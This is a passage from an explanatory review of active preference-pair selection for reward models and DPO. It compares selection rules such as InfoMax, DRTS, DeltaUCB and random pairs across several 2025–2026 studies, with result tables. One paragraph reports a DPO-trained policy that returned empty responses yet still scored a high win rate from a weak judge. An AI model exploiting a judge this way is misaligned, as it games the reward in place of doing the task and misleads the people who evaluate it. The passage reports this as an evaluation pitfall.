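*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared the most selection rules and evaluated both reward models and policies. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote a response, and a selection rule chose two of the 30 responses for comparison. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen network predicted each response's reward and estimated the uncertainty of that prediction.

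A large language model acted as the annotator. It rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average won. The program kept only which response won, not the ratings. Training on the ratings could have fixed the zero point of the reward and shown how much better one response was than the other.

The researchers used each finished set of comparisons to train a new reward model, then tested the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2. They also used the set to train a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the policy to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. The policy score averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality. The table shows improvements over the starting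 model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| Rule | Pair chosen | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| DTS | Two responses likely to be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| DRTS | One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |
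| MaxMin | The best and worst after the judge has rated all 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model, without a judge | +0.100 | +0.137 |

InfoMax is the closest to the maximum-variance rule. Its reward model beat the one from random pairs by 0.019, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues require for a significant difference. Its policy was significantly worse than the one from random pairs, by the 0.008 threshold they use for policies. DTS did worse than random querying on both measures.

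InfoMax might have done better with a different formula. It measures the width of the range of plausible win probabilities, using the separate uncertainties of the two responses:

s( Δ + b(σ_A + σ_B) ) − s( Δ − b(σ_A + σ_B) )

Here s is the logistic function, which turns a reward difference into a probability; Δ is the predicted difference; and b is a scaling factor. The formula therefore gives a high score to two near-copies with uncertain rewards, a pair that would score low on information gain.

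But a better measure of uncertainty might not improve the policy, since the rules that produced the best policies chose pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. The winner of such a pair is often easy to predict, so the answer gives little information about the reward. DeltaQwen produced the best policy of all without collecting any answers. It assumes that the response from the model with 32 billion parameters is better than the response from the one with 0.6 billion.

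The explanation is probably that DPO trains the policy to imitate one response in each pair and avoid the other. If both are excellent, the policy learns to avoid an excellent response. A pair with an obvious winner teaches it something useful even though the label is predictable. DPO therefore benefits from choosing good training examples, which is a different task from choosing informative questions.

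With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, DRTS and DeltaUCB produced better policies than random querying did with 60,000. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 comparisons to match a model trained on the whole original UltraFeedback set. Random querying was highly competitive for training reward models, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the variety of its pairs. It also produced good policies with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but only with many comparisons.

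The two efficient rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, both use uncertainty. DRTS draws random rewards from the model's predictions, and DeltaUCB adds a margin for uncertainty to each predicted difference. The comparison does not include a rule that picks the largest predicted difference and ignores σ, so we cannot tell how much of the two rules' advantage comes from uncertainty and how much from looking for large differences.

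### When random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection when all the responses come from the policy that is learning. At each step, the policy wrote several responses to a batch of prompts, a judge compared selected pairs, and DPO updated the policy. The active rule first chose the prompts where the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. This difference measures how much more training has raised the probability of one response than that of the other. Neither step uses the variance of a reward model, so the study tests active selection more generally.

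The table covers the harmlessness experiments, which used three policies with about 2 to 3 billion parameters and three runs per setting. Each figure is an average over the three policies. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting model's, and the benchmark change shows whether the policy lost general ability.

| Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
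|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.5% | 96.9% | −9.7 points | −1.1 points |
| Beaver | 67.1% | 74.6% | −3.6 points | −0.3 points |
| Skywork | 70.5% | 69.0% | +0.6 points | −0.1 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.7% | 70.0% | +0.3 points | +0.9 points |

Active and random selection each had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations of judge and policy. With the two stronger judges, Skywork and GPT-5-mini, random selection won in five of six. Active selection looks better with DeBERTa and Beaver, but those averages include runs in which training had ruined the policy. One policy trained with Beaver returned empty responses to all 16 test prompts and still had a win rate above 70%, so a high win rate from such a judge is poor evidence of a good policy.

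Active selection seemed to prevent some of these failures. When Beaver was the judge, Google's Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 benchmark points with random pairs and none with active ones. But the standard deviation for random pairs was 15.9 points over only three runs, so a single ruined run could explain most of the loss. Oh and colleagues found that a cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random pairs. They doubt the benefit justifies the extra time.

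Differences in the candidate pools may explain why this result differs from the success of DRTS and DeltaUCB, even though the active rule here also looks for large differences. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent and some very poor responses, and random querying often misses the widest gaps. Responses from one small policy are more alike, so there are fewer wide gaps to find. Other explanations are possible, because the two studies also estimate quality differently, and Oh and colleagues chose prompts as well as pairs.

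The best choice of pairs also depends on the policy. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes a selection rule for DPO, the researchers took two versions of Gemma-2B that had learned from different examples and trained both on the same three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other. The researchers also expect different active methods to perform about equally well when the comparisons are very noisy.

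### A tenfold saving with several possible causes

The largest reported reduction in comparisons comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained Gemma language models with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the performance of a standard method that used 200,000. Their reward model estimates its own uncertainty, and they use information-directed exploration to choose which responses to compare. Extrapolating from their results, they expect the advantage to reach a factor of 1,000 with a million comparisons.

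The standard method was offline, meaning it learned from a fixed set of comparisons. The new algorithm updates the reward model and the policy as answers arrive, so it can collect comparisons of responses generated by the improved policy. It also adds a small positive amount to each reward signal during training. Any of these changes could account for part of the tenfold saving. To measure the contribution of uncertainty, one would have to run the same online algorithm with the same number of comparisons but choose the pairs at random.
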